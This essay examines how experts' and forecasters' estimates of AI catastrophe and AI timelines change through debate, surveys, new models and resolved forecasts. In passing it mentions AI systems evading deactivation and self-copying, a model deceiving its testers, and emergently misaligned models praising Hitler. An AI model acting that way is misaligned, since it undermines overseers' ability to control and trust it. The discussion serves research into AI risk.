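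A person's risk estimate also depends on which outcome they think needs explaining. If humanity's survival requires six safeguards to hold and each has a 95% chance of holding, the risk of catastrophe is 26%. Someone who starts from survival and asks what could end it will naturally reach a lower figure than someone who starts from a powerful AI and asks what could contain it, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

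Readers of the institute's summary argued over whether the concerned group should trust long arguments. One suspected special pleading unless its members also trust such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. The first reader answered that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak. That last point would be more convincing if the sceptics had judged this argument on its merits. If they discount every argument of this kind, their resistance is little evidence of whether this one is sound.

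### Who took part, and what they stood to gain

For the 2023 project, the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. If extreme attitudes bias how people judge evidence, as MacCoun's review suggests, these 22 may have been less likely than most to change their minds. Anyone who had found the other side's arguments persuasive would probably have already adopted a less extreme view. The tournament had a milder version of this problem. According to its full report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

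AI researchers' median estimate is about 5%, and most of them resemble neither camp. The small changes in estimates during these debates are therefore good evidence of how committed people respond to eight weeks of argument, but poor evidence of how a typical machine-learning researcher would.

Participants also had little incentive to change their estimates. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for its long-range questions the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. They could do well at this without reconsidering their own views. In the 2023 project, the organisers paid participants by the hour.

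Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if the participants had applied Bayes' rule perfectly. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they have less reason to fear the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

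The first of these findings also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain innocently. After hearing the other side's reasons for months, participants should have had a fair idea of its estimates, so overestimating them suggests that some had listened less carefully than they were meant to.

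### When it is rational not to move

In the participants' defence, they may have had little to learn. People's estimates should already reflect the arguments they know, so hearing those arguments again should change nothing, however well an opponent puts them. All 11 sceptics had taken part in the tournament, and the concerned participants worked on AI or knew the subject well. The institute similarly says of its search for cruxes that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

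Some evidence supports this defence. At the Harvard book talk, newcomers to the subject moved much more than people who knew it well. An AI Impacts survey of about 570 people fits the defence less well. Arguments for AI risk, presented without counterarguments, raised their estimates by an average of only 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. If people move so little even when most of them haven't studied the subject, familiarity can't be the only reason arguments have small effects.

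The defence also leaves out that participants learned that careful people who understood their arguments still disagreed with them. How much this should matter depends on how reliable they consider the other side, which can be expressed as the weight they give it in an average of the two groups' log odds. Equal weights would have taken both medians to about 1.8%. The concerned group's actual move, from 25% to 20%, implies a weight of about 5% on the sceptics' view, and the sceptics' move implies about 3% on the concerned group's. Even these figures overstate the debate's effect, because they include changes that participants attributed to the news.

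Such low weights would be reasonable for someone with good grounds to think the other side much less reliable, but the groups' overall forecasting records provide none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. However, the participants could not have known this in 2023, and a person may predict the next three years well without being good at predicting 2100.

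### What a paper can add

The debates mostly offered arguments, while a technical paper can report new findings, which is probably a real advantage. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because of events outside the project, and the sceptics repeatedly asked for demonstrations instead of theory. If the median sceptic's conditional forecast is accurate, a well-run test that found AI models able to copy themselves and evade deactivation would change that sceptic's estimate more than eight weeks of discussion did.

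A published result is more specific than a hypothetical one, so two people who read the same paper can at least argue about the same model and the same test. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants imagined different events when they answered the same hypothetical question. A concerned person who was told that an AI had resisted being shut down might picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture one that met the definition only on a technicality.

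People may still disagree about what a finding means. James, a sceptic, said in advance why a positive finding from METR would not alarm him. The abilities might be present "only barely", a model that has them need not harm anyone, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. A reader can raise the same objections to a paper, but nobody is there to answer them. In the 2023 project, an opponent could correct a participant's summary of the other side, whereas someone reading alone can reject an argument without learning that they misunderstood it.

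Some of the most useful evidence can't come from a single paper. Yael's estimate would fall from 22.9% to 19.4% if METR and similar groups had still found no such abilities by the end of 2030. A 2027 paper reporting a null result for one model would be only a small part of that evidence, so she should lower her estimate by correspondingly less.

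## How estimates moved after new models appeared

Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates during the 2023 debates did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. Outside events can evidently change the minds of people whom a debate opponent cannot persuade, and AI researchers notice when a new model is released. Few releases attracted as much attention as that of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers before it, in summer 2022, and again in autumn 2023.

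### Before and after ChatGPT

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare those two surveys with a similar one from 2016. In all three, some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of such machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

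| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of machines that do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance of machines that can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents giving a bad outcome at least 10% | | 48% | 38% |
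| Respondents wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The date in the first row moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3's release, and then by 13 years in the 14 months around ChatGPT's release. The second change is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001 among respondents who had to name a year for each probability).

Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both recent surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved by one year. The date for machines surpassing people at everything may have moved more because researchers hold it loosely. They may also have thought AI would improve faster once it had mastered these tasks, but the 2023 answers support the first explanation. Respondents who gave a probability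 for each of several years put a 50% chance of this 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each probability put it 17 years away. The date for all occupations was also about 70 years later than the date for all tasks, though the two events are nearly the same. Both surveys used the same mixture of wordings, so the 13-year change is real, but a slightly different question can change the date by more.

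The median risk estimate did not change. The mean fell by five points, and fewer people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The mean probability of an extremely good outcome also fell, which we would not expect if ChatGPT had slightly reassured researchers.

Some or all of the fall in the risk figures may also be due to people abandoning the 2022 survey. That year, only 559 of the 738 participants answered the question about outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who left before that question in either year would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share giving at least 10% would be 36% in 2022 and 37% in 2023, and the fall would disappear. If they would all have answered zero, the fall in the mean would shrink from five points to about two. Nothing shows that those who left were so unconcerned, but the comparison depends too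 much on their missing answers to establish that worry declined.

The wording of the question again affected estimates more than the year did. Kestin and Soares note that the mean answer to the plainest extinction question in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, compared with 9% for an extremely bad outcome. This seven-point difference is larger than the five-point change between the two years.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but by other measures researchers had become more concerned since 2016. The median probability of an extremely good outcome halved, and many more people wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. They rated this problem as more important and harder to solve than respondents had in 2016. Most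 of the change had happened by 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

### Different people each year

Each AI Impacts survey is a fresh sample of whoever replied that year, so the median can stay the same even when individual researchers change their estimates. Even if all 738 people from 2022 had answered again in 2023, they would have made up only 27% of respondents. If they had all doubled their estimate from 5% to 10% while the other 73% answered 5%, the median would still have been 5%.

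The expected dates could also have moved without anybody changing their mind. In all three surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. If more of the first group had replied in 2023, the average date would have been earlier.

Grace and colleagues could check whether one change in their sample had affected the results. In 2022 they contacted only researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and in 2023 they added four more venues. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the added venues probably did not cause the shift.

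Response rates were 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and somewhat higher in 2016. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that it paid people to take part. It did find that in 2023 women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk.

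A constant bias can make every estimate too high or too low without creating a trend, but a change in bias can distort the comparison between surveys. The bias could have changed because two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers appeared between the surveys, and a researcher who recognised the subject in 2023 may have had stronger feelings about answering.

The 5% estimate also looks less steady beside a 2019 survey by another team. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked the question about outcomes to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the 524 who replied gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Estimates may have fallen after 2016 and recovered by 2022, or two teams sampling the same field may get 2% and 5% even if opinion hasn't changed.

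AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 it said the results were coming soon, but it does not appear to have published them. The trend therefore has no later data point, and the series does not measure how researchers reacted to the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

### The same people nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closer to measuring individual updates. The institute asked the same people in the summer of 2025 and between 20 April and 11 May 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They assigned a probability to each level of a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

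Averaging the levels by their probabilities gives each person's expected level. Someone who gives even odds to levels 7 and 9 has an expected level of 8, as does someone who is certain of level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these changes among people who answered both times:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
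| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8. That is a modest update for nine months of rapid progress. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

Two surveys of different people would have shown the small average rise, but not that about three panelists sharply lowered their estimates for every four who sharply raised them. Some of that movement is probably noise, since people's answers to such questions vary from day to day. Random variation would mostly cancel out in the average, so it explains the large individual moves better than it explains the rise. To measure the noise, the institute would have to ask some panelists again a few days later, before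 much had happened.

Nine months of events roughly halved the gap between experts and superforecasters on impact, from 0.36 points to 0.17. Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament had left the two groups as far apart on extinction as before. Most of the change on impact came from the superforecasters, whose most common first choice moved from a "technology of the decade" in 2025 to a "technology of the century" in 2026.

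The panel can't show which events caused this change, because several generations of models came out between the two rounds and the institute did not ask for an estimate after each. On 8 May, three days before the second round closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. This was too late for most respondents to have used the result. When the round began, the longest tasks that models could complete this reliably were half that length.

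The larger limitation is that the scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, rather than its risk. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that exterminated humanity could both count as level 10, and a panelist might move from level 8 to level 9 because they had become more hopeful. In the same round, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters, the group that had raised its estimate of AI's impact the most. The panel gave estimates of catastrophe a few weeks later, and asking the same people those questions again would measure how their estimates of risk had changed.

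### What newer surveys ask

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its upcoming attendees, most of them leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

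The question did not mention AI, so the 25% also includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call humans disempowered if their preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

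The survey's median matches the 25% that the concerned group gave before the 2023 debates. But the two groups were different people answering different questions, so the match doesn't show that safety researchers' estimates stayed the same for three years. A summit on existential risk also attracts people who already think the risk is high. The survey measured this community's worry only once, and finding out whether the 59 respondents were changing their minds would require surveying them again.

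A much larger survey seems at first to contradict it. Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3.4% named existential risk, and a further 4% mentioned the alignment or control of AI. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

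A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, because it is happening now, so the London survey does not show that 97% of researchers think extinction is very unlikely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The same people could have given both answers. The London survey also had a response rate of 4%, by AI Impacts' account, and Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped its categories.

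In the most recent survey, which was about policy, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle reported in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. The difference suggests growing caution, but the first survey asked what researchers wanted and the second asked what would make them most optimistic. Researchers' support for a slowdown also doesn't show how high they think the risk is. Someone who thinks the risk has stayed at 5% could begin to favour a slowdown because dangerous systems now seem closer.

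### What researchers say changed their minds

Individual researchers can explain why their estimates changed, which surveys leave out, though they may misremember the reason or prefer a flattering version. The two best-known accounts come from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He was impressed by what recent language models could do, such as explaining why a joke is funny. He also gave a theoretical reason, that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and immediately share them, which brains cannot do. Bengio wrote in August 2023, after ChatGPT's success, that he had revised his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to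 between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Neither of them credited a single technical paper. Models whose abilities they could observe directly prompted both changes, and in both accounts the number that changed was a date. The new date evidently also affected how much they worried, since each man became publicly concerned about catastrophe. Someone who expects a danger in ten years may start to think properly about its size, a question they could leave to others if they expected the danger in a century.

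The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its revisions as they happen. One of the milestones it forecasts is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. Both had moved their dates later in their previous revision.

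A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the dates only slightly earlier. It gave them with somewhat more confidence because it used better evidence and a better model. The original model extrapolated from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The update added data on AI companies' revenue and on *uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up people's work.

So the group's evidence came mostly from repeated measurements, such as task lengths and revenue. A new result of this kind can easily change a forecast because the calculation already uses those measurements. For example, a new point on METR's graph changes the slope, which changes the predicted date. Forecasts of AI's speed have no input for a paper about a model deceiving its testers, so anyone who wants to use such a paper to revise a risk estimate has to come up with the connection themselves.

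Forecasters can also change their dates without new evidence. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecaster who had just given their own dates moved them slightly later after thinking more carefully, and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2195. The median of such a wide distribution can move by a year or two in a quarter while most of the uncertainty remains.

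Public statements about risk rarely include the speaker's earlier estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Now" implies that his estimate had changed, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives a number, about 50% for everyone dying because of AI smarter than humans. That figure can serve as a baseline for later estimates, but without an earlier one from the same person, it doesn't show whether the estimate had changed.

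### Why dates move more than risk

The 13-year change in the forecast date looks much larger than the zero-point change in the risk estimate partly because the two are measured in different units. In 2022, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than humans would be feasible by 2029, and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% by 2047, the year for which the 2023 respondents gave 50%. The odds for 2047 had therefore roughly doubled. The same doubling would raise a risk estimate from 5% to 9.5%, which a survey of this size would have detected. The forecast date did move more than the risk estimate, but by less than the 13-year figure makes it seem.

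The wording of the risk question explains some of the rest. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and then judge its long-run effect, so learning that it will arrive in 2047 instead of 2060 doesn't directly change the answer. Even when a question sets a deadline, earlier arrival may add little to the risk estimate. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. If that expert became certain of this and learned nothing else, they should multiply their estimate of AI risk this century by at most 1.25.

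If earlier arrival makes AI more dangerous, it should raise the estimate further. The panel believes it does, and gives higher risks for rapid progress. AI researchers as a whole do not seem to agree. In the 2023 survey, 39% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress. A new model that makes everyone expect faster progress could therefore worry some researchers, encourage others, and leave the median unchanged.

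Among the 59 respondents at the 2026 summit, those who expected human-level AI sooner were only slightly more worried about its risks. The correlation between a person's date for human-level AI and their risk estimate was −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. This suggests that people don't base their risk estimates largely on their dates. An even stronger sign of this is that the superforecasters on the panel have a median date of 2047, three years before the experts', yet more of them expect AI's effects to be positive.

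The available evidence also favours updates about dates over updates about risk, because each new model shows what AI can do, but no present model shows whether people could control one far more capable than themselves. Irving's full title, which ends "Until It's Too Late", suggests that decisive evidence on the most important questions may not come in time. If this explanation is right, risk estimates should move when people learn something about harm or control, and there are some signs that they do. When forecasters saw the results of the laboratory trial where language models failed to help novices, 40% of them lowered their estimates of an outbreak. The concerned participants who cited the public reaction in 2023 were also responding to news about control, in this case by governments and voters.

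That reaction could have hidden an update in the AI Impacts data too. Between the two surveys, AI advanced suddenly, which might have raised researchers' estimates, and governments began to discuss regulating it, which might have lowered them. A researcher whose estimate rose by three points and then fell by three would report no change. The surveys had no question about reasons, so their data cannot distinguish this researcher from one who never reconsidered.

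Many respondents probably belong to the second kind, since few had a particular interest in the subject and Field found many experts unfamiliar with the main ideas in AI safety. If their 5% only means "unlikely", a better chatbot might not change it. That would also explain why the median stayed the same after 2016 even though many more researchers wanted safety research. If so, people who have thought hard about the risk should have changed their estimates more than those who haven't. AI Impacts has released its anonymised answers, and in 2023 it recorded how much thought each respondent had given the subject. Comparing these with the 2024 data, once published, could test this.

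## What failed forecasts did to risk estimates

Since 2022, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and many of them had written down probabilities that anyone can now check. Forecasters can dismiss an opponent's argument more easily than a failed forecast of their own. Hardly anyone has asked those who underestimated AI's progress whether they also raised their estimates of its risk, and it is not obvious that they should have.

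### The tournament's short-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

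| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with an 8.6% chance will sometimes happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence against a forecast. Four surprises are harder to attribute to bad luck. If the outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models probably contributed to all four. If they count as one typical surprise, the ratio falls to about 3, and a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now place about three-quarters of their trust in the experts on the speed of AI progress.

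Both groups expected climate technology to progress faster than it did, the opposite of their mistake about AI. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. As with AI, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but here that made them less accurate. The experts' better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field.

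Across all 38 questions, neither group was reliably better. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Individual participants did not beat two rules that require no expertise: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation.

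Someone forecasting next year's models should therefore start from the trend and average their own guess with other people's. This advice is much less useful for forecasting catastrophe, because a forecaster who always predicted no change would have a perfect record on human extinction until it happened.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI progress nor their reputation for accuracy is much help in judging whether their low estimates of AI risk are right.

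People had relied on the superforecasters' reputation before the results came out. In 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* preferred their lower figures for catastrophic risk because participants with low estimates had been better at predicting other people's forecasts, those with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and the scant evidence on track records favoured superforecasters over experts. The superforecasters had no clear advantage on the questions that have since resolved, which weakens the last reason.

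Skill at predicting other people's forecasts may not be a good guide either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computer systems that might have experiences, found that this skill was largely unrelated to participants' beliefs about the subject. No correlation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Forecasting skill could still be relevant to judging long-term risk, despite the near-zero correlation. With only 38 questions, luck affects people's scores a great deal. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero with at most 169 participants. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, which can make it hard to detect a link that exists across the whole population.

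The questions were also poorly suited to settling the disagreement. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its risks. Suppose one person puts AI risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%, but both gave a model a 20% chance of reaching a certain test score. If a model reaches that score, both have made the same mistake, so the result provides no evidence about which of them is right about risk.

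More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts nine to one. But it would be evidence about when such AI arrives rather than how dangerous it is.

### A year of forecasts by worried people

The superforecasters had low estimates of AI risk and expected slow progress. By contrast, half of the 421 people who took the 2025 AI Digest survey expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The organisers had recruited them mainly through a newsletter and the social network X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

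Epoch AI published these results, in which some of the starting figures were already out of date when people answered:

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
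| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans calling technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, although the RE-Bench forecast may have been less accurate than it appears. The RE-Bench score came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would invite scrutiny, so their forecasts partly reflected what companies would publish.

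Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same for autonomy, meaning abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. Both levels rose. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the level for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did too.

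Many had argued that a model would struggle to devise a truly new kind of threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right but overlooked another way for a model to reach OpenAI's high level, which was to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. It thinks GPT-5.2 did this. But one such event hardly refutes a 30% forecast, and OpenAI's classification doesn't measure harm. In Active Site's trial, language models from the summer of 2025 gave novices no detectable help with laboratory work.

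Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect high scores soon and human-level machines much later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do elsewhere. Similarly, the respondents' good forecasts of benchmark scores do not support their high estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Their forecasts about AI's effects on the world were worse, with some too high and others too low.

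### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done well.

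Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, but he also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three of his other forecasts for the panel were still within the ranges he had given.

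The timing of this exercise exaggerates the pattern. In October 2026, people could already tell if AI had outpaced a forecast for December, but it was too early to tell if it would fall short. The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, which counts as a miss because Todd's source put the total at $100 billion in July. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies might be too high, but nobody could score it yet. Still, the timing can't explain the forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had beaten by the end of 2025.

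Todd blames his inaccurate forecasts on two errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Progress that doubles a low score from 2% to 4% should also raise a score of 10% to about 20%, not 12%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

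The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance, by the end of 2027, of solving a problem of the kind the survey asked about, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The survey's results are public after all, and its answers about risk would extend a series that otherwise stops in 2023.

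### Predicting what a paper will find

Most of these forecasts predicted where a trend would be on a certain date. Researchers have less often tried to predict the result of a particular experiment, though this is closer to what happens when a paper surprises a reader. Before publishing the first paper on emergent misalignment, the research team asked other researchers how surprising they would find each result on a long list. The list mixed the real findings with plausible invented ones, so respondents couldn't tell which were real.

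The 2025 blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes team member Owain Evans as saying that researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the models' praise of Hitler and hostility to humans. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Evans said these reactions came from "a little survey" and knew of no theory that had predicted the result. Evans's summaries don't give the number of respondents or their ratings, so they don't show how surprised the researchers were.

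The survey is valuable mainly because many people claimed after publication that the result was obvious, and someone who misremembers their expectations will think they have nothing to update on. One critic told Evans that the result seemed fairly straightforward, and Evans replied that researchers who had not seen the results did not expect them. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which was correct but would also have fitted many other results.

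But surprise doesn't determine how much a person's estimate of AI risk should change, or in which direction. If a result was equally unlikely whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe, it shouldn't change a reader's estimate, however surprising it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI, would not have predicted emergent misalignment, yet he called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought it suggested that a model's good qualities were linked, so that training it to write secure code might also help keep it honest and kind. In his view, this could make early AI systems useful for longer before they turned on people, without changing the final outcome. Another reader could just as reasonably have become more worried after seeing a model recommend violence.

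#### Programmers who expected AI to help

In the best-measured case, experts predicted an effect in the wrong direction. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through a popular code editor.

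| Who estimated | Expected change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning | −38% |
| The programmers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The programmers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The outside experts knew the details of the study and could earn money for accuracy, but the incentive was weak. Most could earn at most $50, and an error of 0.2 in the predicted ratio of times reduced the payment by only $2. The programmers, who had done the work themselves, changed their estimate by only four points and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Yet their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so a person can evidently understand a task well and still misjudge AI's effect on it.

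The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The people studied were working on code they knew better than any model did, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to other settings or later models. In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

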